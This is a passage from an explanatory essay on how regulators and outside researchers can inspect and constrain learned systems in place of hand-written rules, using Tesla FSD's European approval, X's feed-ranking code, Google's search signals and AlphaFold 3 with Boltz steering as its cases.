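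Neither Tesla's answer nor any finding by NHTSA appears to be public. The investigation was still under way in June 2026, according to the *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group. In a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version exists.

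People outside NHTSA therefore have much less information. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on. The record did not distinguish FSD from Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, so a reader cannot tell which software missed the stop sign. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) also found that redactions in federal records limited what the public could learn.

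Outsiders can still detect some violations by watching the cars. In September 2026 a member of the public sent NHTSA three video links as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) says the agency is deciding whether to investigate. Such a video could prove that a car broke the limit, but it could not show whether the cause was a setting, a missed sign or something else in the network.

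### Europe's exemption for new technology

In the European Union, a national authority must approve a vehicle or driving system before it goes on the road. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. Driver-assistance systems in Europe normally have to meet UN Regulation 171, which limits what they may do and sets out when they must involve the driver.

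Article 39 of the EU's approval law allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer explains why the technology is incompatible with existing rules and proves with tests that it is at least as safe as those rules require. According to *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), slides from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, an end-to-end system may not meet Regulation 171 because engineers sometimes cannot practically bind it to specific limits and because traditional tests may not give repeatable results.

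Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page of evidence for its application, claims more broadly that the network chooses a path by continuous probabilistic optimisation, which is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Tesla requested five exemptions. The comparisons below are with people driving Teslas that have active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

| What Tesla wanted FSD to do | Some of the evidence it offered |
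|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres and omit hands-on-wheel requests on highways, if a camera can monitor the driver | 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes |
| Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions during lane changes |
| Start manoeuvres even when the driver seems distracted or has just received a warning | Only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes followed a driver-monitoring warning within seven seconds |
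| Corner harder than the regulation allows | 55–75% fewer events with sideways acceleration of at least 3 m/s² |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to suit the traffic | At or below the median speed of surrounding traffic in 98% of high-speed cases |

Most of these exemptions don't follow from the network's design. A few lines of code outside the network could prompt the driver to hold the wheel, block a lane change after a warning, or cap the car's speed. RDW notes that Ford already had an Article 39 approval for hands-off driving on motorways, so that request was not new.

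Speed is the clearest example. Tesla's application refers to adjusting a maximum speed, and ETSC wrote to ministers that FSD can be set to help a driver exceed the limit. This suggests that speeding is controlled by a setting that a regulator could still order Tesla to remove, much like the rolling stop.

The cornering limit is harder to enforce. A car's sideways acceleration is v²/r, where v is its speed and r is the radius of the curve. At 10 m/s on a curve with a radius of 25 m, this is 4 m/s², and a written check could reduce it to 3 m/s² by slowing the car to 8.7 m/s. But if the car is swerving to avoid a child, enforcing the limit could cause the crash. An exemption for emergencies would address this while keeping the limit for ordinary driving.

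### The evidence for the Dutch approval

RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026, after examining it for more than 18 months. The approval applied only in the Netherlands at first, and the driver remains responsible for the car.

Tesla's largest body of evidence comes from its customers, who drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025. Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. But drivers choose when to use FSD, and Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It describes the results as observational associations, not causal estimates.

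A simple example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, on one type of road, easy miles produce one crash per million and hard miles produce four, whoever is driving. If 90% of FSD miles are easy but only half of manual miles are, the crash rates per million miles are

FSD: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

manual: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5

In this example, FSD appears to cause 48% fewer crashes even though it makes no difference. The real imbalance may be much smaller, and some of the reductions Tesla reports are larger than 48%. But comparing similar roads, as Tesla does, isn't enough to rule the problem out.

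Tesla's own drivers also tested FSD, covering over 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD's performance. By the 3/n rule, this is compatible with a rate as high as one such collision every 264,000 miles. On fixed routes in six European cities, the system passed over 99% of more than 230,000 tests at features such as traffic lights and crossings, with no safety-critical events. It passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. These tests partly address the problem of drivers choosing easy conditions, because Tesla chose the routes and recorded the weather and time of day.

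In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW says it did not rely solely on the manufacturer, Tesla. It made over 1,000 of its own test runs, spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, and had its data experts review Tesla's statistics. It also compared European test vehicles using FSD with recent Teslas that lacked it. The assessment included data from 1.8 million km of European driving with FSD.

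This evidence is more relevant than the American fleet figures, because RDW considers the US and European versions of FSD not comparable. But it covers less than a thousandth of the distance that customers drove with FSD in 2025. RDW published no test results, so outsiders cannot judge whether the greater relevance makes up for the smaller sample.

### ETSC's questions and RDW's reply

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions, published as *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). ETSC asked for evidence that FSD improves safety beyond the crash-avoidance systems that EU law already requires. It also asked whether the driver monitor can detect a phone in someone's hand, whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other countries, and how RDW had assessed the risk of drivers relying on FSD too much after weeks of use. It also asked how RDW had dealt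 with the American investigations, including the one into red lights.

RDW published its explanation after a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June and did not address it to ETSC. The explanation answers the question about monitoring. Tesla has to report every month instead of every year, and RDW said nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW did not define a relevant incident or mention the American investigations, and it withheld some information, citing commercial confidentiality.

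RDW had also changed its safety claim from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" by June. The later wording is closer to what Article 39 requires. In neither version did RDW answer ETSC's question about the benefit over a car with only the mandatory safety systems.

The EU as a whole has not yet decided whether to approve Tesla's system. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch lead. Approval across the bloc needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The responsible committee did not vote at two earlier meetings, and its next meeting was moved from 1 to 15 December. EVMagz, citing Reuters, reported that Nordic regulators had reservations about the system's name, its handling of speed limits and its driving on icy roads.

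Tesla has at least given way on the name, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW has approved changes to the system. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed the system needs safety-related changes before any EU-wide approval. It is unclear whether the changes RDW approved include these.

The vote will also affect other manufacturers. Under Article 40 of the same law, an authorisation would require the Commission to start adapting the rules themselves. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that when the committee decides in private on one company's exemption, it is also deciding on future regulation.

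### Are crash rates a better test than rules?

Tesla's case for using statistics has some force. Traffic rules are only a means to what people want, which is fewer crashes. The rolling stop broke the law, but Tesla knew of no crash it had caused. A car that obeys every limit can still drive badly, and a driver who watches the road may prevent a crash that the software would have caused. Tesla argues that judging FSD only on how it manoeuvres would overlook driver monitoring and the other parts of its safety design.

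Crash rates are the right measure of whether a supervised car crashes less overall, provided the comparison is fair. Some critics dispute Tesla's comparison. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the company's safety statistics misleading and incomplete.

Even a fair comparison would miss some faults. If FSD ran the light at one junction every time, a fleet average over 2 billion miles would hardly change. Complaints, crash reports and media reports prompted the red-light investigation. An average also applies only to the software that was driving at the time, so each new release needs new evidence. By contrast, once Tesla had disabled the rolling stop, it could keep it disabled in later releases.

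Article 39 requires the manufacturer to show safety equivalent to the requirements it wants to avoid, not just a good average. For the rule against starting manoeuvres when a driver seems distracted, the obvious test is to compare FSD with and without that rule. Tesla instead compared FSD with manual driving and showed that warnings were rare. But 2.5% of 513 million lane changes is still about 12.8 million, and the case for this exemption depends on how safe those were.

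The speed evidence has a similar weakness. Tesla measured whether FSD kept pace with surrounding traffic, not whether it obeyed the legal limit. By that standard, rolling through stop signs would count as normal driving, since by Tesla's own figure 99.5% of drivers do it. But pedestrians may rely on cars to stop when deciding whether to cross.

Besides reading code or counting crashes, regulators could require a car to stop fully at, say, 99.9% of stop signs and test it on a varied set of junctions, as Tesla already does for roundabouts and crossings. By the 3/n rule, showing that a car meets this standard would take about 3,000 stop signs without a failure. A car that failed would need more training or a separate hand-coded check. The regulator would have to repeat the test after any update that might have changed how the car drives.

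## Social feeds and web search: replacing ranking rules

Social networks and search engines use *ranking systems* to choose what to show first. Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023, a few months before it became X, and X published code for a successor in January 2026. In the documentation, X (2026) says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Heuristics are rules of thumb, and a *feature* here is a number that describes a post, its author or the reader, such as how often the reader has liked that author's posts.

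### What people could read in 2023

*Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* describes how Twitter gathered candidate tweets from several sources, ranked them with a machine-learning model, and then applied rules such as removing tweets from authors the reader had blocked. According to the newsletter helloai, the system had hundreds of hand-engineered features, spread across services that different teams had built over a decade.

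The ranking model was already a learned component. It predicted how likely the reader was to take each of several actions, and a formula combined the predictions:

score = Σ (w_i × P_i)

P_i is the predicted probability of an action, and w_i is a weight that people set. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click on a profile. PostEverywhere, a vendor of social-media tools, quotes the repository's April 2023 documentation as giving weights of −74 for feedback such as muting the author and −369 for a report. A reply that the tweet's author then engaged with had a weight of 75.

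Outsiders could draw useful conclusions from these numbers. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noticed that the formula apparently ignored how long a reader paused on a tweet. It approved of this, because rewarding pauses promotes trashy content that people stare at but would never share. It also inferred from the large negative weights that readers could improve their feeds by marking tweets they disliked. Amnesty International (2025) based a technical assessment of X on the public code, a year after false claims on the platform accompanied racist riots in British towns.

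Misreadings were common too. Social Media Today passed on a summary in which a like was worth 30, a retweet 20 and a reply only 1, almost the reverse of the ranking formula. Those numbers apparently came from another part of the code. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, wrote that a reply was worth 27 retweets, but it was actually worth 27 likes. Readers also found labels such as `author_is_elon` and `author_is_republican`, which some took as proof of special treatment. Anil Dash, a technologist quoted in Fortune (2023), thought the reality was probably boring. The labels showed that the code distinguished these authors, but readers had to trace how the code used the labels to find out whether it favoured anyone.

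Twitter did not release its training data or the model's *trained parameters*, the numbers that produce each P. Without them, nobody outside the company could calculate a real tweet's score. The Knight Institute also warned that platforms often adjust their action weights, so a published table is useful only while the company keeps it up to date.

### From retrieval to final score in 2026

The successor system first gathers posts from two sources. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the reader follows. Phoenix, the main learned component, searches posts from all other accounts. One of its networks turns the reader's history of likes, replies and other actions into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another does the same for each post. Phoenix multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals.

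Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen, and posts with muted words or from blocked authors. Next, a transformer adapted from the language model Grok-1 predicts what the reader would do with each remaining post. *x-algo*, an outside reading of the May 2026 code, counts 19 predicted actions. Four are negative: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post.

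X combines the predictions using the same kind of weighted sum as in 2023. It then lowers the scores of posts from repeated authors, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow, and sorts the results. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent content.

People still set much of this by hand. The table gives settings from the code that X released on 13 August 2026, as reported in Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) and in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with AI's help.

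| What people set | Setting in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Action weights | For example, like 0.5, reply 5, copying the link 20, report −234 |
| Repeated authors | An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and none less than 25% |
| Accounts the reader doesn't follow | Score multiplied by 0.75 |
| Small authors | One little-seen post by an author with under 1,000 followers can rise to about 15th place |
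| Mutual follows | Reply weight of 20 instead of 5 for original posts |
| Variety | A final reshuffle separates similar posts |
| Filters | Blocked authors, muted words, spam labels and others |

X's claim is therefore true, at most, of the inputs to Phoenix. X makes this narrower claim further down in the documentation: no manual feature engineering "for content relevance". Elsewhere in the system, the May code still looks up each post's language, its engagement counts and a mutual-follow score. The bonus for mutual follows is a hand-made feature, because someone decided that it matters whether two people follow each other and set the bonus at 15. The August code also includes SimClusters, one of the services from 2023, as a source of posts.

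X says it made the change because it greatly simplifies the data pipelines and servers. The documentation includes no measurements of whether the feed improved, so nobody outside X can say how much worse, if at all, the old features made it.

### What outsiders could run

According to PPC Land, Musk promised in January 2026 to update the public code every month. The releases differed greatly in what outsiders could check.

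| Release | Action weights | Trained parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| January 2026 | No | No | No |
| May 2026 | No | A small demonstration model | No |
| August 2026 | Yes | Not those of the live model | Synthetic data only |

VentureBeat (2026) reported that the January code hid the action weights, so outsiders knew less about the formula than they had three years earlier. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). He was troubled that such releases give people the sense they could use them for an audit.

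The August release addressed part of this criticism. It made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said people could run the ranker outside the company. A ranker trained on synthetic data shows how the calculation works, but its predictions about a real post would mean little.

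Many people promptly misread the new weights as well. They divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added an explanation to the code that the weights multiply the probability that a given reader will report or like the post, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If the model predicts a 5% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

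X also began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where some users can download statistics on the labels X has applied to their account and posts over the past month. This lets people affected by the filters check how X has labeled them, which they couldn't do with the public code alone. The page covers the filters but doesn't explain why Phoenix rated a post highly.

### One post in both systems

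Suppose a stranger posts that the city should ban cars, and both systems make the same predictions about how one reader will respond. The probabilities below are invented, and the table leaves out actions for which only one set of weights is available.

| Action | Probability | 2023 weight | 2023 points | 2026 weight | 2026 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 4% | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
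| Repost | 1% | 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 3% | 13.5 | 0.405 | 5 | 0.150 |
| "Not interested" | 0.1% | −74 | −0.074 | −43.2 | −0.043 |
| Report | 0.02% | −369 | −0.074 | −234 | −0.047 |
| Total | | | 0.287 | | 0.090 |

The 2026 system then multiplies its total by 0.75, because the reader doesn't follow the author, which leaves about 0.068.

An auditor with these numbers could explain that the post ranks high because the model expects a reply. Without the reply term, both totals would be below zero. This inspection point is more faithful than the object lists that Tesla's network can output, because the probabilities determine the score. The weights are also a constraint point, since X could halve the reply weight without retraining anything.

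Comparing the two years is harder. The reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5, but replies do not necessarily matter less now, because a different model produces the probabilities, other weights changed too, and only the order of posts within one feed counts.

The auditor would next want to know where the 3% came from. In 2023 a Twitter engineer could look up a named input, such as how often the reader replied to posts on this topic, then change its value and see whether the prediction fell. In 2026 the inputs are the reader's past actions and embeddings, so an engineer would have to delete past actions instead. If removing last week's replies about cycling cut the 3% to 1%, the 2026 total would fall to −0.010, and those replies would explain the ranking. These tests are fairly easy to interpret because Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates. But the engineer has to guess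 which actions to delete, whereas the 2023 system had a list of named inputs to test.

Outsiders could not run either test on a real post in 2023 or 2026 because they had neither the live model's parameters nor the reader's history. They could only conclude that posts likely to attract replies tend to rank high.

A political slant that Phoenix learned in training would be hard to find in the new code, because it would have no label like `author_is_elon` to search for. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from a German media-research institute, quotes the expert opinion that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a worldview into the algorithm, since the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The page gives no measurement to support this. The 2023 model also predicted engagement, so it could have learned the same thing despite its hand-made features.

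### Google kept most of its signals readable

Google made the opposite choice for web search, at least until early 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google, contains notes of a conversation with Hyung-Jin Kim, who started the company's page-quality team. According to the notes, engineers had hand-crafted almost every ranking signal except RankBrain and DeepRank, which use language models. They did so because "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix".

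Hand-crafting a signal often means choosing a curve. The notes mention the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that turns any quantity x into a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − t)))

The threshold t is the point where the score reaches one half, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose x is the number of links to a page from trusted sites, k is 0.1 and t is 50. A page with 60 links scores 0.73. If spammers start buying links, an engineer can raise t to 80, and the page's score drops to 0.12. The engineer can work out the new score of every other page in the same way.

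For most signals, engineers use regression to fit the curve to data from clicks, page content and human raters' judgements. The signals are readable because people chose the inputs and the shape of the curve, even where a program found the exact numbers. Some signals are simpler. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* reports that Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, described the Navboost signal as "just a big table" of how many clicks each result received for each query.

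Kim said that Microsoft relied on complex machine learning for Bing, which made faults harder to fix and gave Google a big advantage. This is a competitor's opinion, given without figures. Google's lawyers took part in the call, and Google had a legal reason to stress its engineers' manual work, since the notes repeatedly include the argument that rivals could copy that work if the court made Google share its click data. Even so, the account of how engineers adjust signals is specific, and it matches the general advantage of a formula over a network.

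Another exhibit from the U.S. Department of Justice describes Google's growing reliance on learned signals from RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed. Google found that it could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled the traditional signals, and that combining learned and traditional signals gave better results. Kim's notes mention eDeepRank, a system meant to break down the output in this way for transparency, though Kim knew little about its details. If the finding is right, keeping the readable signals improved the results, but the exhibit gives no measurements.

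Google also limits where the learned models act. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* describes how Google uses signals to cut tens of thousands of documents to several hundred before later stages that include machine learning. Google also avoids simply predicting clicks. According to the second exhibit, clicks are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for what users want. X's formula, by contrast, is built almost entirely from predictions of this kind.

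Google's hooks are for its own engineers, however. The public has seen redacted exhibits and leaked documents that named parts of the ranking system but left out the curves and thresholds. People outside Google therefore can't look up t the way anyone can look up the weight of a reply on X.

### Questions from the European Commission

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms. Articles 34 and 35 oblige X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its services (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. Two years later, it fined the company €120 million for breaking the DSA's transparency rules, the first fine under the law (Crowdfund Insider, 2026, *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions*).

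On 26 January 2026 the European Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender systems. It said it would examine whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks, "including the impact of its recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system" (CGTN, *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems*, 2026).

This demand can work better without written rules than the one US car regulators made about Tesla's rolling stops, because it concerns effects and does not require finding a function to turn off. To answer it well, X would need to measure what its feed spread before and after the switch. Article 40 of the DSA also lets the Commission require an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tested it. Article 38 gives users a blunt way to constrain the system by requiring the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling them.

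### Testing a feed from outside

Researchers can also study a feed without its code, by comparing what it shows with what people would otherwise have seen. In early 2023, a team led by Smitha Milli asked Twitter users about tweets from their ranked feeds and from chronological feeds. The ranked feeds contained more anger and hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. Nobody could have learned this from the published formula, because the result depended on the trained model and on what people were posting. But the experiment could not identify which weight or feature was responsible.

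Such experiments need a lot of data to detect small effects. Suppose political posts make up 10% of a feed in order of time and 12% of the ranked feed. For this gap to be twice its standard error, the researchers need n posts from each feed, where

√(0.10 × 0.90 / n + 0.12 × 0.88 / n) = 0.01

This gives n ≈ 2,000, though in practice the experiment would need more because posts in one person's feed resemble each other. An experiment of this size would probably miss a rule that affects one post in 10,000. But someone reading the August code can find a filter that removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian law during the 2026 elections.

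Researchers can isolate a cause by setting up pairs of automated accounts that differ in only one respect, such as whether they follow a certain author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that Phoenix uses learned numbers for each user as well as the user's recent actions, so two accounts that behave identically may still get different feeds. Researchers would need many pairs to average out these differences.

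An outside experiment is therefore better than reading the code for measuring what a learned ranker does overall, but worse for finding rare rules or explaining one post's ranking. The two methods work best together, because the code can suggest what to test, such as the fourfold reply weight for mutual follows, and an experiment can check whether the live feed behaves that way. That check matters because a reader of the repository cannot tell whether X runs the same code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July 2026 to invite third parties to verify that it does.

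The information from both methods also goes out of date. Milli's team studied the 2023 ranker, so their results may not hold for Phoenix, and the August weights apply only until X changes them.

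## Protein and weather models: dropping built-in physics

Proteins and weather obey known physical laws, so a prediction that breaks one is wrong whichever model produced it, whereas nobody can look up the correct order for posts in a social feed. Scientists used to build many of these laws into their software. Google DeepMind has since removed most of the built-in geometry from AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, and several groups have replaced the equations of weather forecasting with networks trained on past weather.

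### How AlphaFold 2 kept molecules in shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or *residues*, that folds into a particular shape. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, introduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts that shape from the order of the residues. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, a review, explains that its last stage treats the residues as a "gas" of rigid bodies. The network chooses a *frame* for each residue, consisting of a rotation R and a shift t. If an atom sits at position a in a standard model of the residue, its position in the protein is

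x = R a + t

Suppose two atoms in the standard model are 1.5 ångströms (Å) apart, where 1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre. Turning and shifting a residue doesn't change the distances within it, so the atoms stay 1.5 Å apart whatever R and t the network predicts. A rotation also can't turn the residue into its mirror image. An engineer can prove both properties from the formula without running the network, which makes the frames a verification point. Each residue also has a side chain that can twist around its bonds. AlphaFold 2 predicted a *torsion angle* for each twist, and changing that angle doesn't change the bond lengths either.

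The frames didn't prevent every impossible shape, because each residue moved independently and neighbours could drift apart or overlap. The developers added training penalties for faults such as broken links and overlapping atoms. The penalties made these faults rarer but didn't rule any of them out.

### What AlphaFold 3 replaced

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduces a single model meant to handle DNA, RNA, ions and *ligands* (small molecules, such as drugs, that attach to proteins) as well as proteins. Frames and torsion angles suit amino acids, which come in a few standard types, but become complicated for arbitrary molecules. The penalties had also needed careful tuning.

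AlphaFold 3 instead predicts the raw coordinates of every atom by *diffusion*. During training, the network receives a known structure with random noise added to its atom positions and learns to predict the true positions. It learns local details such as bond lengths from removing a little noise, and the overall shape from removing a lot. To make a prediction, AlphaFold 3 starts from random positions and removes noise step by step. This design doesn't use residue frames or torsion angles, and its training has no geometric penalties.

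AlphaFold 3 beat strong specialised methods in all but one of the categories tested. On PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 proteins with ligands attached, it placed the ligands far more accurately than traditional docking programs such as Vina, even though those programs received information from the solved structure and AlphaFold 3 did not. It also predicted single proteins and protein complexes better than the latest version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes. On RNA, it did not match the best competition entry that had help from human experts.

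Little of this gain in accuracy can be credited to removing the geometry, because Abramson and colleagues also changed the rest of the network and the training. They did observe that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's last stage had only a modest effect on accuracy, which is the closest they came to testing the removal separately. The old geometry's main drawback was probably that it made other kinds of molecules hard to include.

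### Mirror images, overlaps and invented folds

Many molecules have two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. This property, called *chirality*, matters in drug design because the mirror image of a drug may not fit the same protein. On the PoseBusters benchmark, AlphaFold 3 got the chirality wrong in 4.4% of cases, although its input included reference structures with the correct form.

That rate was what remained after selection. The program made 25 predictions for each case and divided a prediction's ranking score by 100 if the ligand had the wrong chirality or overlapped the protein. A clean prediction would almost always win, so in most of the remaining cases all 25 probably had one fault or the other. If a fraction p of predictions is clean, and the predictions are independent, the chance that none of the 25 is clean is

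(1 − p)^25

This is 0.4% when p is 20%, but 28% when p is 5%. Picking the best of many predictions works well for molecules the model often gets right but badly for those it nearly always gets wrong.

AlphaFold 3 also sometimes predicts overlapping atoms. In complexes made of identical chains, entire chains have overlapped. Penalising overlaps when ranking predictions made them less common, and almost all that remained were in very large complexes of protein with DNA or RNA.

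The third fault is that AlphaFold 3 can invent a compact, plausible fold for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 drew these stretches as long ribbons, which a biologist could recognise at a glance. AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model, which produces sharp local detail even where it is uncertain. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by adding AlphaFold 2's predictions, including the ribbons, to the training data, much as Stockfish's first network learned from the evaluation it later replaced. AlphaFold 3 also usually gives invented folds very low confidence scores, but a reader who looks only at the shape may miss that warning.

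### Adding physics back at run time

Boltz-1 is an open-source model that follows AlphaFold 3's design and has similar faults. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, corrected most of them without retraining the network. Their method, called *steering*, uses a hand-written energy function E that is zero when a structure obeys a list of rules and rises as it breaks them. For two atoms i and j in separate chains with no bond between them, the overlap term is

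max(0.725 (r_i + r_j) − |x_i − x_j|, 0)

where r is an atom's radius and x its position. Two carbon atoms with radii of 1.7 Å have to be at least 0.725 × 3.4 ≈ 2.47 Å apart. If the network puts them 2 Å apart, the term is 0.47. Other terms cover chirality, bond lengths and angles, flat double bonds and chains that lie on top of each other.

At each step t of the diffusion, the network outputs x̂_t, its current guess at the finished structure. The program starts with a correction Δ of zero and repeats the following update several times:

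Δ ← Δ − ∇E(x̂_t + Δ)

The gradient ∇E points in the direction E rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the atoms towards a structure that breaks fewer rules. Here, this pushes the two carbon atoms apart. The next diffusion step starts from x̂_t + Δ instead of x̂_t.

The program also develops several candidate structures in parallel. Every third step, it copies promising candidates and drops others at random, using weights based on

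exp(λ (E_previous − E_current))

with an adjustment for the corrections already made. If λ is 1, a candidate whose energy has just fallen by 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one whose energy has not changed. AlphaFold 3's ranking can only choose among finished structures, whereas steering acts while the atoms can still move.

Wohlwend and colleagues call the steered version Boltz-1x. They used rules from PoseBusters to check the top-ranked predictions of four models on recently published structures. Chai-1 is another model of the same general type.

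| Model | Predictions that passed every check |
|---|---|
| Chai-1 | 27% |
| Boltz-1 | 43% |
| AlphaFold 3 | 58% |
| Boltz-1x | 97% |

They describe Boltz-1x's accuracy as similar to that of the other models. If so, developers restored a constraint with little or no loss of accuracy, but the model needed more computation. *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, an evaluation of the successor model Boltz-2, notes that steering increases memory use and running time. Leike's measure of an alignment tax, the extra compute needed to run a model, would capture this.

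The 97% result shows that steering enforces the rules people wrote down, but it is weak evidence about any others, because the checks cover nearly the same faults as the energy function. For example, one check requires atoms in separate chains to be at least 0.75 times their summed radii apart, and the energy function pushes them to 0.725 times. Steering also left 3% of predictions with a fault, whereas AlphaFold 2's frames always kept each residue's internal geometry correct.

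A prediction can have valid geometry and still be wrong. Boltz-2 can also use steering, and it predicts how tightly a drug binds to a protein. The paper that introduced it, *Boltz-2*, says the model sets a new standard in physical grounding. But when *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery* tested the model on two large sets of compounds, it did not consistently find a single main binding site. Among the top 100 compounds, its predicted binding strengths did not correlate with those from detailed physics simulations.

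### Does built-in symmetry help large models?

AlphaFold 3 also dropped *equivariance*, the kind of symmetry that Brehmer and colleagues built into their network for colliding objects. A network f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every rotation g. Suppose a network predicts the force on each atom in a water molecule, and the force on one hydrogen atom is (1, 0, 0). If someone turns the molecule by 90° about the vertical axis, the force should turn with it and become (0, 1, 0). An equivariant network always gives the turned version of its first answer. An ordinary one might give (0.03, 0.98, 0.01), though it can improve by training on rotated copies of its examples, a method called *data augmentation*.

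Brehmer and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one on 400,000 simulated sequences. Each network saw 3 to 10 objects at two moments and predicted where every corner of their surfaces would be at the next. The researchers varied the training compute C from 10^16 to 10^19 operations and fitted a curve to each network's error:

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

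The equivariant network had about half the error throughout. The data fit a constant advantage and a shrinking one equally well, because the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap. On the fitted curves, the advantage falls from 2.3-fold to 1.8-fold over this range and would disappear near 10^27 operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested.

The advantage was greater when training data was scarce, but data augmentation closed that gap if training repeated the same examples thousands of times. The "ordinary" network also had some built-in physics. Brehmer and colleagues made both networks move each object as a rigid whole because this had substantially improved performance in early trials.

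Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four designs on up to 34 million molecular structures and found a growing advantage for forces between atoms. The last column converts their measured exponents into the effect of ten times more compute.

| Design | Built-in treatment of rotation | Exponent | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message-passing network | None | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
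| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation does not change | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

They also tried to teach the ordinary network symmetry with a training penalty based on five rotated copies of each molecule. This used six times as much compute and did not improve the exponent. The benefit therefore seems to come from the architecture, but symmetry may not explain all of it, because the designs also differ in other ways, such as how many atoms they model together.

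Kreiman, Bai and colleagues provide opposing evidence in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (2025). They trained a plain transformer on molecules from the same collection, without built-in rotational symmetry or a list of neighbouring atoms. With a billion parameters, it was competitive with an eSEN network at predicting energies and forces for the same training compute. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had excluded plain transformers because training became unstable at larger sizes, so the ordinary network they tested may have been a weak representative of models without built-in symmetry.

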